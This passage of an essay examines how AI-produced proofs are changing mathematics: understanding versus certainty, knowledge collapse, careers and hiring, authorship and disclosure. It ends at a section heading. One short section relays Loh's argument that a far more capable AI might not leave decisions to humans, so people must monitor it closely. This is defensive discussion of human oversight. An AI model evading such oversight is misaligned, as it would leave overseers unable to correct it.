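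De Toffoli and Duede argue that people who say AI has "solved" mathematics make two mistakes. One is to believe that AI really solved the Navier-Stokes problem. They compare its answer to 42, which the computer Deep Thought gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. They admit that OpenAI provided much more than a bare answer, including a formal proof that makes the result certain. But they say a real solution needs a proof that is both logical, so that a machine can check it, and intelligible, so that people can grasp its ideas and use them elsewhere.

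The two kinds used to go together, but AI can now produce one without the other. De Toffoli and Duede quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which says a proof matters for Navier-Stokes because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

Besides solving problems, mathematicians develop concepts, connect distant subjects, educate people and produce work that others value for its beauty. They would still have all this to do even if an AI produced a perfectly clear proof.

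The essay is a good answer to anyone who thinks mathematics ended in September 2026, but a poorer one to Strogatz, who was supposing that AI would also explain its proofs well and pose the questions. AI could then supply most of what De Toffoli and Duede say is missing. People would have to fall back on the "retreat" after all, and say that mathematics is worth doing even if AI does it better. That position is stronger than De Toffoli and Duede suggest, since chess and Go players have held it for years.

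Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, attacks the logic of the comparison with Go in "Knowledge Collapse", which Boston Review published in June 2026. He describes an argument that he says has been circulating among mathematicians: AI solved Go after people said it never could, and mathematics is also a game, so AI will solve mathematics. Harris objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because what is true of one game may not be true of another. He is right, but an invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and within six months AI had proved several of the theorems that mathematicians most wanted.

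### People who can judge and direct AI

People might also need mathematics to keep control of what AI does. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts and formally proves that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. Mathematicians and experts in public services can turn the complaint into a new requirement, such as a maximum waiting time, and ask AI whether any plan satisfies it. If none does, they can compare the cost of adding resources with the effects of relaxing another requirement.

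The proof was correct, but the residents disagreed about what the plan should achieve. However good AI becomes, somebody has to decide how long a wait is acceptable. The example shows that citizens and officials need enough mathematics to see which assumptions they can dispute. It doesn't show that professional mathematicians would have to translate the complaint into mathematics, because AI could probably help with that too. A country might need millions of people who can recognize disputable assumptions and very few who could have proved the theorem.

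Braverman (2026) applies a similar idea to research in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. He complains that mathematicians keep asking what will happen to their subject instead of deciding what they want to happen. Kontorovich observed on the panel that even when AI generates its own questions, somebody has told it to do so and is paying for the electricity. The choice therefore belongs to whoever is paying, which at present is mostly a few companies.

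Loh makes the most ambitious case that society will need more people with expertise, in mathematics and in every other field. He starts with the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish, which he thinks every industry should publicly adopt. He then observes that no intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one. If AI becomes much more capable than people, we can't count on it to leave decisions to us, so people have to remain in charge in every field.

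Older software followed instructions that people had written, Loh continues, whereas a frontier AI system is a network of artificial neurons that people can't decipher. People therefore have to watch the points where such systems could do harm, and they must know the field well enough to notice when something goes wrong. He doesn't mind a car that goes faster than people can run, but he objects to one that goes too fast for them to steer. As AI spreads, this monitoring would require more qualified people than there are, and the shortage would slow AI's progress.

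Loh was partly answering economists who thought mathematicians should adapt and give up control. One of them, Joshua Gans, described the dispute as a field's incumbents losing control. Loh's axiom is a sensible reply, because mathematicians who follow it would accept changes in their own work and show that they serve everyone.

The later steps are weaker. A company that leaves these posts empty saves money, so the jobs will exist only if governments or customers insist on them. His observation also raises a difficulty for his own plan, since people who are much less capable than an AI system may not be able to supervise it. (Loh mentions Geoffrey Hinton's one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother.)

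### Avigad's nineteenth-century precedent

In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who works on logic and formal proof at Carnegie Mellon University, is more optimistic about research. He begins with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that mathematics had a second birth in the nineteenth century. Around 1800, mathematicians mostly studied particular numbers, formulas and curves. By 1900 they also studied groups, manifolds and infinite sets, and much of the calculation that had occupied their predecessors had lost its prestige.

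Avigad's main example is a lecture that Bernhard Riemann had to give to qualify as a teacher at Göttingen. Riemann offered three topics, and Carl Friedrich Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for, the foundations of geometry. The lecture introduced manifolds, spaces that people can study without placing them in a larger space. Felix Klein remembered that young mathematicians in the late 1860s found the lecture dark and hard to understand. Decades later, Albert Einstein built general relativity on Riemann's ideas.

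Avigad advises mathematicians to respond to AI by solving harder problems and thinking bigger thoughts. He points out that nobody imposes problems on them, so they can choose what interests them and decide which solutions they like best. He adds that developers could not have trained an AI system to make Riemann's choices, because the benefits of those choices were too diffuse and took too long to appear.

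The precedent does show that mathematics can flourish after a prized skill loses its value. In the 1860s Paul Gordan became famous for long calculations with invariants, expressions that stay the same when the coordinates change. In 1888 David Hilbert proved a much more general theorem with hardly any calculation. Invariant theory changed permanently, but mathematicians had more to do than before.

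However, a person had the bigger thought in 1888. If AI also comes to think bigger thoughts than people do, the nineteenth-century example is no guide. Avigad's argument about training is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon, but such judgements can date quickly. In slides for a November talk, he recalls telling audiences as recently as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics.

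His account of why mathematics feels good is more convincing. He suspects that mathematics exercises abilities so important to survival that evolution made them pleasurable to use. If so, people would still enjoy using these abilities even if they no longer needed them, much as people with cars still enjoy running.

### Keeping a human culture of knowledge alive

Harris worries more about the culture mathematicians share than about individuals. He quotes the mathematician Stefaan Vaes, who told the Queen of the Belgians that mathematicians chose their profession "because we like it", and Pierre Deligne, who was pleased to learn that he could earn his living by playing. To Harris, this makes mathematics a rare surviving example of unalienated labour, work in which people control what they do and recognise the result as their own.

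Harris contrasts this with an offer that an AI firm sent to his department in January, promising senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model. The firm that commissioned the work would have owned the results. Mathematics is a gift economy in which people share ideas freely and nobody can own an understanding. Harris accepts that computers have helped mathematics greatly, and he ends by hoping that people can still choose to devote their lives to it.

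The phrase "knowledge collapse" comes from an economic model. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains it with an investor who needs to know about shares and bonds in general and about how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both at once, and in doing so they add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An investor who gets excellent personal advice from AI may not bother to learn, in which case she adds nothing to that shared knowledge.

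Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find that if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts, general knowledge may eventually vanish even though the advice remains good. More accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it can make them worse off. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help.

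A doctoral student who asks AI for the one lemma she needs is a little like that investor. Without AI she might have read half a book, found a mistake in it and told a colleague. But in the model, people produce the general knowledge, whereas AI now proves general theorems itself. In mathematics the likelier danger is that the literature keeps growing while fewer people can read it. The model's result also depends on certain conditions, and nobody has measured whether mathematicians meet them.

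At a meeting in Heidelberg in September 2025, Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences said AI was doing mathematics very well without any understanding of it and asked, "Where is our place?" Margaret Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports that he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that he would accept it if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles" to get one.

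Fourteen months later his wish came true with a correct proof that nobody could explain. The oracle image is still a little too grim. Visitors to an ancient oracle had to trust its priests, whereas anyone with enough computing power can check a Lean proof, and mathematicians can study it until they understand it. He is also not simply a pessimist. Bischoff interviewed him in August 2026, and *Can AI make mathematics more human?* presents his view of AI's effect on mathematical work as favourable.

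Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest a better role than priesthood. They want mathematicians to care less about who owns a result and more about looking after a shared culture, which includes interpreting what AI finds and repairing the existing literature. This is a rather weak reason for one person to do mathematics, because the culture would survive without her. It is a better reason for a society to support some mathematicians, since everyone could benefit from the culture and nobody has much incentive to pay for it alone.

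### Who would pay for it

Windows on Theory recalls that kings and nobles supported mathematicians for centuries, and that Pierre de Fermat had a day job in the law. Governments began to pay for pure research only after royal academies and research universities appeared, from the seventeenth century onwards. If governments stopped paying, mathematics would go on, but far fewer people could give it their full attention. Hampshire expects this to happen. He writes that mathematicians get paid to prove theorems, and that under the present system nobody will pay them to do it slowly for fun.

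The usual argument for publicly funding mathematics is that research driven by curiosity turns out to be useful in ways nobody can predict. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, but people now use them for encryption and satellite navigation. If AI could do the research, though, the same argument would support paying for computers instead of mathematicians. Windows on Theory replies that nobody could tell for decades whether AI's research was as useful as people's, so it would be unwise to remove people from research soon. That is a good reason to keep some human researchers as insurance, but it doesn't settle how many.

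Venkatesh would like mathematicians to embrace the humanistic side of their subject. He says they have presented it as a science, at least since the Second World War, partly because science gets more funding. His suggestion fits the reasons for doing mathematics that hold up best as AI improves, but it could cost mathematicians funding. Oberbrunner, in *Morning Coffee*, quotes a finding that the federally funded share of American humanities research shrank by 61 per cent between 2011 and 2023, compared with 11 per cent in science and engineering. Harvard's humanities scholars alone lost more than $2 million in federal grants, including a fellowship at a Latin dictionary.

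Vakil thinks mathematicians have a stronger case than that. Mathematics is one of the most popular subjects at Stanford, and most students who choose it have no plans for a doctorate. They want a way of thinking that is useful in many careers. He fears that politicians will justify cuts that are happening anyway by saying that children no longer need to learn science if they can ask an AI model. But his case for teaching depends on employers still wanting people who can think mathematically. If AI did their work too, the need for Yang's citizens and Loh's supervisors would be the main practical reason left to teach so many students.

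Even where funding continues, it may go to the wrong work. In a column in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson worries less that AI will replace mathematicians than that universities will stop supporting the slow work of understanding. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University told Olson that theorems had only ever been the "residue" of that work. Bessis argued much the same in April, in an essay subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". Universities could cause that destruction if they keep funding the production of theorems after it has become easy.

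## Training, hiring and the position of young mathematicians

If universities keep rewarding the wrong work, mathematicians who still need a university to hire them have the most to lose. A doctoral student has to build her record now, when a model could produce most of what she would put in it, while a 55-year-old professor already has a record from before AI.

### How a mathematical career has worked

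A doctoral student usually works with a supervisor who knows which questions in the field a beginner could answer. The student's first problem should be hard enough to teach her something but feasible within a year or so. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes a young mathematician whose first paper came about because an older student needed some simple but tedious calculations to extend earlier work. The beginner learned a lot from doing them and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

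Later problems need much more preparation. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) estimates that internalising a deep and difficult piece of mathematics for the first time takes three to five years of hard work, roughly the length of a doctorate. After the doctorate, the student takes one or more temporary research posts (postdocs), then applies for a permanent or tenure-track position. A tenure-track position becomes permanent if the university is satisfied after about six years. At each stage a committee looks at her papers and reads letters from people who know her work. The committee assumes that someone who proved these theorems understands the field and will prove more.

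*Centaur Math* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recalls doctoral students who worried about competing with celebrated computer scientists such as Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson. Its author used to tell them they could avoid the competition by choosing problems the stars had no time for. Students now ask how to compete with Claude and ChatGPT, and the old advice is hard to give.

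Many mathematicians have also relied on a few techniques they know better than almost anyone else. Roman Sauer has one that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that this technique and two papers related to it appeared in OpenAI's October solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. An established mathematician can take this as a compliment, but someone who has just spent four years mastering a technique may wonder what she has to offer if a model can apply it to every problem in the literature.

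### Where AI breaks the sequence

AI is especially good at the kind of problem that supervisors give to beginners. A good first problem is precise, uses known methods and probably has a short solution. A supervisor who needs the answer can now get it from AI in an afternoon. The student can too, and so has to decide every day to work on the problem without AI.

Even finding suitable problems is becoming harder. A summer research programme for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota, has found topics by looking through all new preprints in combinatorics and related subjects. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz write in *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) that the number and nature of these preprints are changing so dramatically that the organisers may soon have to abandon this method or have an AI assistant sort the preprints first.

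Even if the student finishes a project and writes it up, a hiring committee can no longer tell from the paper who had the ideas. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system used the same OpenAI model in different ways on one problem. Before AI, two independent proofs would have been good evidence that both sides were skilled, but if both sides consulted the same model, the ideas in both proofs may have come from it.

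Journals are unlikely to help hiring and tenure committees work out how much of a candidate's work is their own. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports an emerging consensus on the editorial boards he belongs to that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it came from AI. He agrees, but points out that the committees have long relied on the prestige of those journals. Counting papers is an even less reliable way to judge candidates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a University of Chicago statistician who wrote 200 papers in under a year with AI's help and defended their quality, though the publisher removed them.

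The student may also lose the project before she finishes it. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues' survey belonged to a research group that had agreed to work on a problem in the traditional way, with little help from AI and none in finding ideas. The group presented its unfinished work to a graduate student it had invited from another university. Afterwards the visitor privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The respondent was not surprised that AI could solve it, but was unnerved that the visitor had given the problem to a model without warning anyone.

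The visitor may have meant to help, and did not rush to publish. But the group had no good option. If its members ignored the proof, they could spend months on a question whose answer their leader already had. If they read it, they would lose the experience of finding the ideas themselves, which was why they had avoided AI. They would also have to decide how much credit to give someone who had apparently done little more than copy a question from a talk. The account is anonymous, so nobody outside the group can check it. Still, it shows that a rival no longer needs to know the field, or even to have heard of the problem before that day.

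Some people already share less, as Tao feared they would. One respondent loves discussing unfinished work but is now afraid to, after collaborators' papers were "killed by concurrent AI work". Some of that work followed the discovery of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite ones can approximate and one of the ten results OpenAI announced in August. Another respondent says it is no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. A third complains that partial results have become impossible to publish, because somebody may quickly prove the full result. Partial results used to make up much of a beginner's record, so losing the chance to publish them may do more damage than losing a few famous conjectures to AI.

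AI can also delay a project without solving its problem. One respondent's work stalled for several weeks because of a closely related paper written entirely by AI. The respondent could not understand the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly.

Other respondents had benefited from AI. They could clear up a confusing step in a paper without waiting for their next meeting with a supervisor, and they got stuck less often. One found AI probably at least as helpful as a supervisor. Ken Ono, a number theorist who left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, said in Physics Today's *Q&A* that a beginning graduate student would need three months to a year to discuss his research at the level he reached immediately with a 2025 model. Such models help students who want to talk through their work, but they also leave supervisors with less need to talk to students.

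### Beginners and people with tenure

Tao warns that AI threatens beginners more than senior academics, and so endangers the supply of future mathematicians. His warning is hard to dispute, since tenure protects senior academics' salaries and their early theorems still show what they could do without help. Baker, who has found AI a fantastic tool at his own career stage, also thinks graduate students are particularly in peril. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

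Naomi Sweeting, who has just started a tenure-track post at MIT, calls the difference a "class divide". In Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*, she says some people at the very top are excited about AI, while many with less secure jobs are deeply worried. Money adds to the divide. Of the 181 people who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 per cent used their own money at least in part, 23 per cent got access through a department or university, and 20 per cent through a supervisor or research group. One student at the Philadelphia congress was paying for one of Claude's more expensive plans to keep up.

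Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, between 17 September and 8 October. Of the 266 who answered a question about their plans, 69.9 per cent had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics after their doctorate or postdoc. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, so the mood may have worsened since.

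The seven in ten would include a student whose chance of staying had fallen from 90 to 85 per cent as well as one who had decided to quit, so the figure doesn't show how many will leave. The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. Asking the same people in two years where they work would be far more informative.

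At the congress in July, Scientific American's reporter asked doctoral students whether they would press a button to stop AI from doing mathematics, and they split roughly in half. Denisse Escobar Parra, a student in Santa Barbara, expected fewer jobs but was willing to bet she could get one. "I just want to know the truth," she said. A survey respondent thought it inconsistent to find mathematics beautiful but give it up because AI does it better.

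Senior mathematicians disagree about how bluntly to warn young ones about AI. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. Michael Harris objected that such statements from a Fields medallist are bound to discourage people from entering the field. Tsimerman replied that people should be able to talk about things that are true but scary. If the forecast is right, students need to hear it before they commit five years to a doctorate. But even a wrong forecast could empty graduate schools, and it would then appear to have come true.

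Ono gave a similar warning at Berkeley two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement. He told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the audience was angry and that he couldn't get through a single slide without more questions. One person was not sure what to take away from the talk, which was a reasonable complaint because advice to "brace" doesn't tell a student what to do.

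### Jobs, places and money

Some evidence suggests that academic mathematics in the United States is shrinking, but politics and budgets explain the losses much better than AI does. Harris wrote in Boston Review that the country had lost 200 mathematics PhDs this year because of cuts to graduate programmes. Ravi Vakil also says that programmes are accepting fewer students, and he describes massive funding cuts and fewer visas for foreign mathematicians. American departments settle most of their doctoral admissions by mid-April, before AI's first famous result, on unit distances, came in May.

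Hiring takes longer to show an effect. American universities advertise most research posts in the autumn and make offers in the winter, so the first full hiring round since the Navier-Stokes proof is still going on. *The Dialectical Theorem* predicts that committees will insist on applicants who have added to people's understanding of mathematics and can explain it well, and that once the posts are filled, the community will be able to infer what the committees really valued.

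Etingof and Gerovitch, both in MIT's mathematics department, give several reasons to expect posts to survive. Students will still want human teachers, and universities change slowly. Donors have endowed some positions specifically for mathematics, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. They add that people with mathematics doctorates who left academia have had excellent job prospects. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney finds it hard to believe that the number of teaching posts will fall much, since smartphones and Google did not make teaching mathematics less valuable.

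These reasons apply more to the profession as a whole than to any particular beginner. Endowments often pay for chairs, which go to senior people. A university that still needs calculus teachers could hire them on contracts that leave no time for research. Employers outside academia valued mathematicians for analytical skills that AI is now acquiring. One survey respondent feared that administrators would compare a postdoc's yearly salary with AI tokens at a twentieth of the price.

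AI companies have hired mathematicians, including Tsimerman and Ono, and Colin Defant started a residency at Axiom Math while he was writing about the Duluth programme. But a few moves by accomplished people are weak evidence of how many ordinary new graduates the companies will want. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who has worked with Google's AI team, expects fewer jobs in mathematics overall and thinks the remaining ones will go to those who adapt.

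### Hiring people for what they understand

"Mathematics of the Future", by Etingof and Gerovitch, dated 5 October, sets out the fullest plan for adapting. They want mathematicians to abandon what they call "ownership culture", in which standing depends on proving results first and on publication lists. Because AI can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help, they would instead judge people by their "intellectual agency", which they define as deep understanding, judgement, vision, the ability to communicate, and care for a shared mathematical culture.

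A publication list doesn't show those qualities, so Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring to rely more on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and work with others. Papers would still count, but would not be decisive on their own. For example, a committee could ask someone who had written about the Jacobian conjecture why the known counterexamples need at least three dimensions and what goes wrong when one tries the same construction in two. Someone who had only prompted a model for the formula would soon struggle to answer.

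In September, Harvard's CMSA held a closed meeting, the *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI* (2026). *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) reports that the participants recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to its oral defence and other in-person assessments. A working group in theoretical computer science suggested that committees read at most three works by each applicant and ask for a "chalk talk", given at a blackboard.

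Pal and Park use a mathematical model to work out when such tests would change what students do. An applicant chooses between deep study and shallow study with AI. Deep study takes δ more effort, and the job is worth W to her. The recruiter sees how many papers she has and whether she passes an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass, and those who don't fail with probability τ.

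Suppose recruiters hire only applicants who have many papers and pass, and that she can write many papers either way. If she studies deeply, she gets the post and ends up with W − δ. If she relies on AI, she gets the post with probability 1 − τ, which is worth (1 − τ)W on average. Deep study is worthwhile if

W − δ ≥ (1 − τ)W, which is the same as τW ≥ δ.

If the interview catches 80 per cent of candidates who don't understand their field, she should study deeply as long as the burden of the extra effort is no more than 80 per cent of the post's value to her. If it catches only 10 per cent, she would do better to skip deep study and risk being caught, unless the extra effort is very small.

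Suppose recruiters interview 60 applicants with many papers, of whom 20 studied deeply and 40 relied on AI. If the interviews screen out 80 per cent of the second group and none of the first, 28 applicants pass, and 20 of them, or 71 per cent, understand their field. If the interviews screen out only half of the second group, 40 applicants pass and half of them understand their field.

The model has other stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. In one, recruiters are satisfied with papers alone, every applicant who can use AI to write them does so, and the interview makes no difference. In another, nobody studies deeply, so recruiters learn nothing from a pass and hire no one. In the outcome closest to Etingof and Gerovitch's plan, recruiters hire anybody who passes the interview, even with few papers, and all applicants with high or medium potential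 study deeply.

Several of these outcomes can be stable under the same conditions, and which one occurs depends largely on what students expect. A department that wants them to study deeply should probably announce now that it will hire people with few papers, rather than wait to see who applies. It would also have to keep its word, because students will look at who gets the jobs.

### Cost, bias and scale

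Interviewing applicants takes far more time than reading their publication lists. If 400 people apply for a post and three professors each spend an hour with every applicant, the department needs 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work for one person. In practice it would first cut the 400 to a shortlist, and papers are the easiest way to do that. An applicant who studied deeply and wrote little might then never be interviewed. The limit of three works per applicant helps because it removes the advantage of having 20 papers, but someone still has to read up to 1,200 works.

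Rich universities can afford in-person examinations more easily than poor ones, and so can rich applicants if they have to travel. Video calls would save money but make it easier for applicants to get help from a model during the examination. Committees might fly in only people they already know about.

Bias is a more serious objection. In Pal and Park's model, everybody who understands the field passes, but real interviews also fail people who understand it because they are nervous, slow to answer or speaking in their third language. Talks and discussions also give committees more room to favour people like themselves. Bessis observed that rewarding theorems had protected the profession from favouritism, and that protection would weaken. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University has noticed that access to the best models and collaborations with AI companies seem to go mainly to well-connected,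 mostly male mathematicians. She worries that an "old boy's club" could return.

Committees could reduce the problem by asking every candidate the same questions, using examiners from outside the department and allowing time to prepare. An oral examination would still be less impartial than a proof, but it should be compared with current publication lists, which increasingly favour people who can pay for the best model and don't mind using it. Some errors from nervousness may be acceptable in a test that AI can't pass on the applicant's behalf.

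### Learning with AI and without it

Etingof and Gerovitch would also use more talks, oral exams and joint work in graduate education, and they discuss how students can learn both with AI and without it. Etingof had already advised students in May, in *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), to make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". A student follows this advice if she asks a model to explain one step of a proof and then works out the rest, but not if she obtains a whole paper she can't explain, even if the theorem is new.

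Many cases are harder to judge. One respondent to the survey used to struggle through difficult arguments but now sometimes asks AI to explain them step by step, and finds it harder to struggle through the next one each time. Another always had ideas after starting to use AI but missed some obvious observations, because people who are given several suggestions are less likely to look for more. Both learned something from the model, but they also lost some skill, too gradually to notice from day to day.

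A supervisor could give a beginner a suitable project even though ChatGPT could do it, as the respondent who started with tedious calculations recommends. But a doctoral student who spends a year on such a project may have nothing to publish, and under the old hiring rules that would ruin her chances. Reforming training therefore depends on reforming hiring, because a department that protects its students from AI while other departments still count papers would harm them.

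Etingof and Gerovitch also propose AI-assisted research labs, where people would think about problems together, use AI with care and check its output. This would be a large change for mathematicians, who often work alone or with one or two others. At OpenAI's meeting in August, Sébastien Bubeck said collaboration might grow larger still, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said mathematics might become like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem, or like physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators.

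A lab could restore something beginners are losing, because they would have colleagues to learn from and useful work even without a theorem of their own. But the benefit depends on the kind of work. Several professors had asked one survey respondent to check AI-generated proofs, which the respondent found insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Labs also make it harder to see who contributed what, so they would work best where committees already judge people by talking to them.

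Some young mathematicians don't want to use AI. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote in an essay quoted by Coda Story that language models pose "an existential threat to the mathematical community". Sweeting says on her website that she does not use AI, partly to show graduate students that they don't have to. Etingof and Gerovitch call such mathematicians "AI-vegan" and say the profession should respect their choice, but also write that "there is no button to opt out".

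Respect for people who refuse to use AI will not help them much if refusing ends their careers. One doctoral student in the survey avoids AI, believing that relying on it now would weaken the ability to solve problems later, but sees students who use it publishing more and looking better to employers. A hiring committee that talked to both kinds of student at a blackboard might well prefer the one with fewer papers, but having fewer papers could keep that student from getting an interview.

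## The rules and institutions mathematicians propose

For many of the problems AI has caused, a rule helps only if journals, universities and companies in many countries follow it. A department that hires people for what they understand, for example, can't do much for its students while other departments count papers. Scientific American reported that Tao, in his July lecture, called the situation "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". No central body can impose new practices on the profession, so mathematicians have had to write declarations, lobby publishers and advise companies.

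### Who counts as an author

Readers use the author's name on a paper to know whom to credit for the ideas and who is responsible for mistakes. When AI finds the proof, the person responsible for it may have come up with none of the ideas.

On 2 June 2026, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) asked mathematicians to reserve authorship for people. It came out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union, which organises the profession's congress, endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed by the end of July.

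The central passage reads, "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". Human authors alone are responsible for a proof's correctness and citations. Because AI models often reuse published ideas without citing their source, Alper and colleagues want authors to search for the earlier work that made a result possible, and to say so in the paper if they can't trace it.

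Of the two companies with the most famous results, however, OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). OpenAI did this as early as May, with its paper on the unit distance problem. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that when a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company deserved the credit.

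OpenAI defended its practice when it announced its ten results of the summer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* expresses respect for the Declaration's signatories but argues that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent what the system did. OpenAI also said it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Anthropic's practice shows more openly where the ideas came from, but nobody can hold Claude accountable for an error.

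Journals can enforce a rule about authorship, and many already have one. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI authors because software can't take responsibility for a paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a stricter policy, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, that requires every author to be an identifiable human being who contributed ideas and takes responsibility for the whole paper. The policy also bars collective authorship, so ACM journals would have to reject both companies' bylines.

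Alper and colleagues also want mathematicians to insist on peer-reviewed publication, but the companies don't need journals. OpenAI's October manuscripts and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis became famous without them. At the end of July, no signatory of the Declaration listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, according to *Mathematics is not rational, really!* in Michael Harris's newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Harris is one of the Declaration's sixteen authors.

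Timothy Gowers took part in the Leiden conference but had not signed the declaration by then either. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he writes that he has no strong quarrel with most of it. His main objection, which Silicon Reckoner quotes, concerns a future AI system that reads the literature, picks problems, solves them and writes the proofs in a formal language. No person would then have anything to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales, known for his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, refused to sign for the same reason. Both men think AI is already the rightful author of the unit distance counterexample.

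Harris replies that authorship is a social convention, so mathematicians have to choose a rule rather than deduce one. He gives the example of the 1984 gas leak from a Union Carbide tank in Bhopal, after which courts argued for decades about who was responsible, but nobody proposed blaming the tank. He also points to particle physicists, who have had to define authorship for very large teams. In 1988, years before its detector measured anything, a collaboration at Stanford agreed that every physicist in it would be an author of every physics paper. Another collaboration required twelve hours of work a week for authorship.

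Harris is right that logic alone won't settle the matter, but Gowers's example still shows a problem with the Leiden rule. If every proof must have a human author, someone may get credit for a proof she contributed nothing to, and hiring committees already struggle to tell who had the ideas. Papers could avoid this by stating separately who or what found the proof and which person is responsible for it. One of Harris's readers suggested something similar, with AI as a co-author and people taking all the responsibility.

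Even a strict rule about bylines would not protect human credit for long. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use but not the older results those depend on. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that if AI writes a growing share of the papers in between, fewer and fewer citations will lead directly to a person. Careful attribution can slow this a little, but the Declaration contains no remedy.

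### Saying how AI was used

People who disagree about authorship can still agree that a paper should disclose what AI did. Alper and colleagues recommend a section on tools and computing in every paper. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and it opens with Kretschmer's own. He used a model to find historical examples and legal precedents, find words he could define but not recall, and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself.

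Voluntary disclosure has worked only partly. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at all 152 new papers in two subfields from one week in September.

| What the paper disclosed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No statement about AI | 85 | 56% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 35% |

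Because the 85 papers have no statement on AI use, the share of all papers that involved AI in the mathematics could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if none of those 85 did, to 91 per cent, if all of them did. Among the papers with a statement, about four in five reported using AI for the mathematics. But authors who had used it may have been more likely to include a statement, since those who hadn't often saw no need to mention it.

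De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, wrote to every paper's authors. He had received 33 replies when he published his results, and several authors promised to add a statement. Some refused to name the model they had used. He thinks a good statement should specify the model, the theorem or lemma the authors used it for, and whether they used it to explore ideas, prove something or review a draft. He thinks authors should also disclose money or early access from an AI company.

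Disclosure seems to be spreading. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November, according to Quanta Magazine. The share in De Bie's sample was 40 per cent, counting help with language. The two figures cover different papers, so the increase is uncertain. The publisher Springer has told the journal De Bie helps edit that it will require disclosure statements for all new submissions by the end of the year.

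A publisher can refuse a paper that lacks a statement about AI use but can rarely check whether the statement is true. Authors also have a reason to disclose little if committees think less of work done with AI. Mandatory disclosure would therefore reveal more about honest authors than about the rest. Still, it takes an honest author only a few minutes and seems unlikely to slow discovery.

### Too many papers

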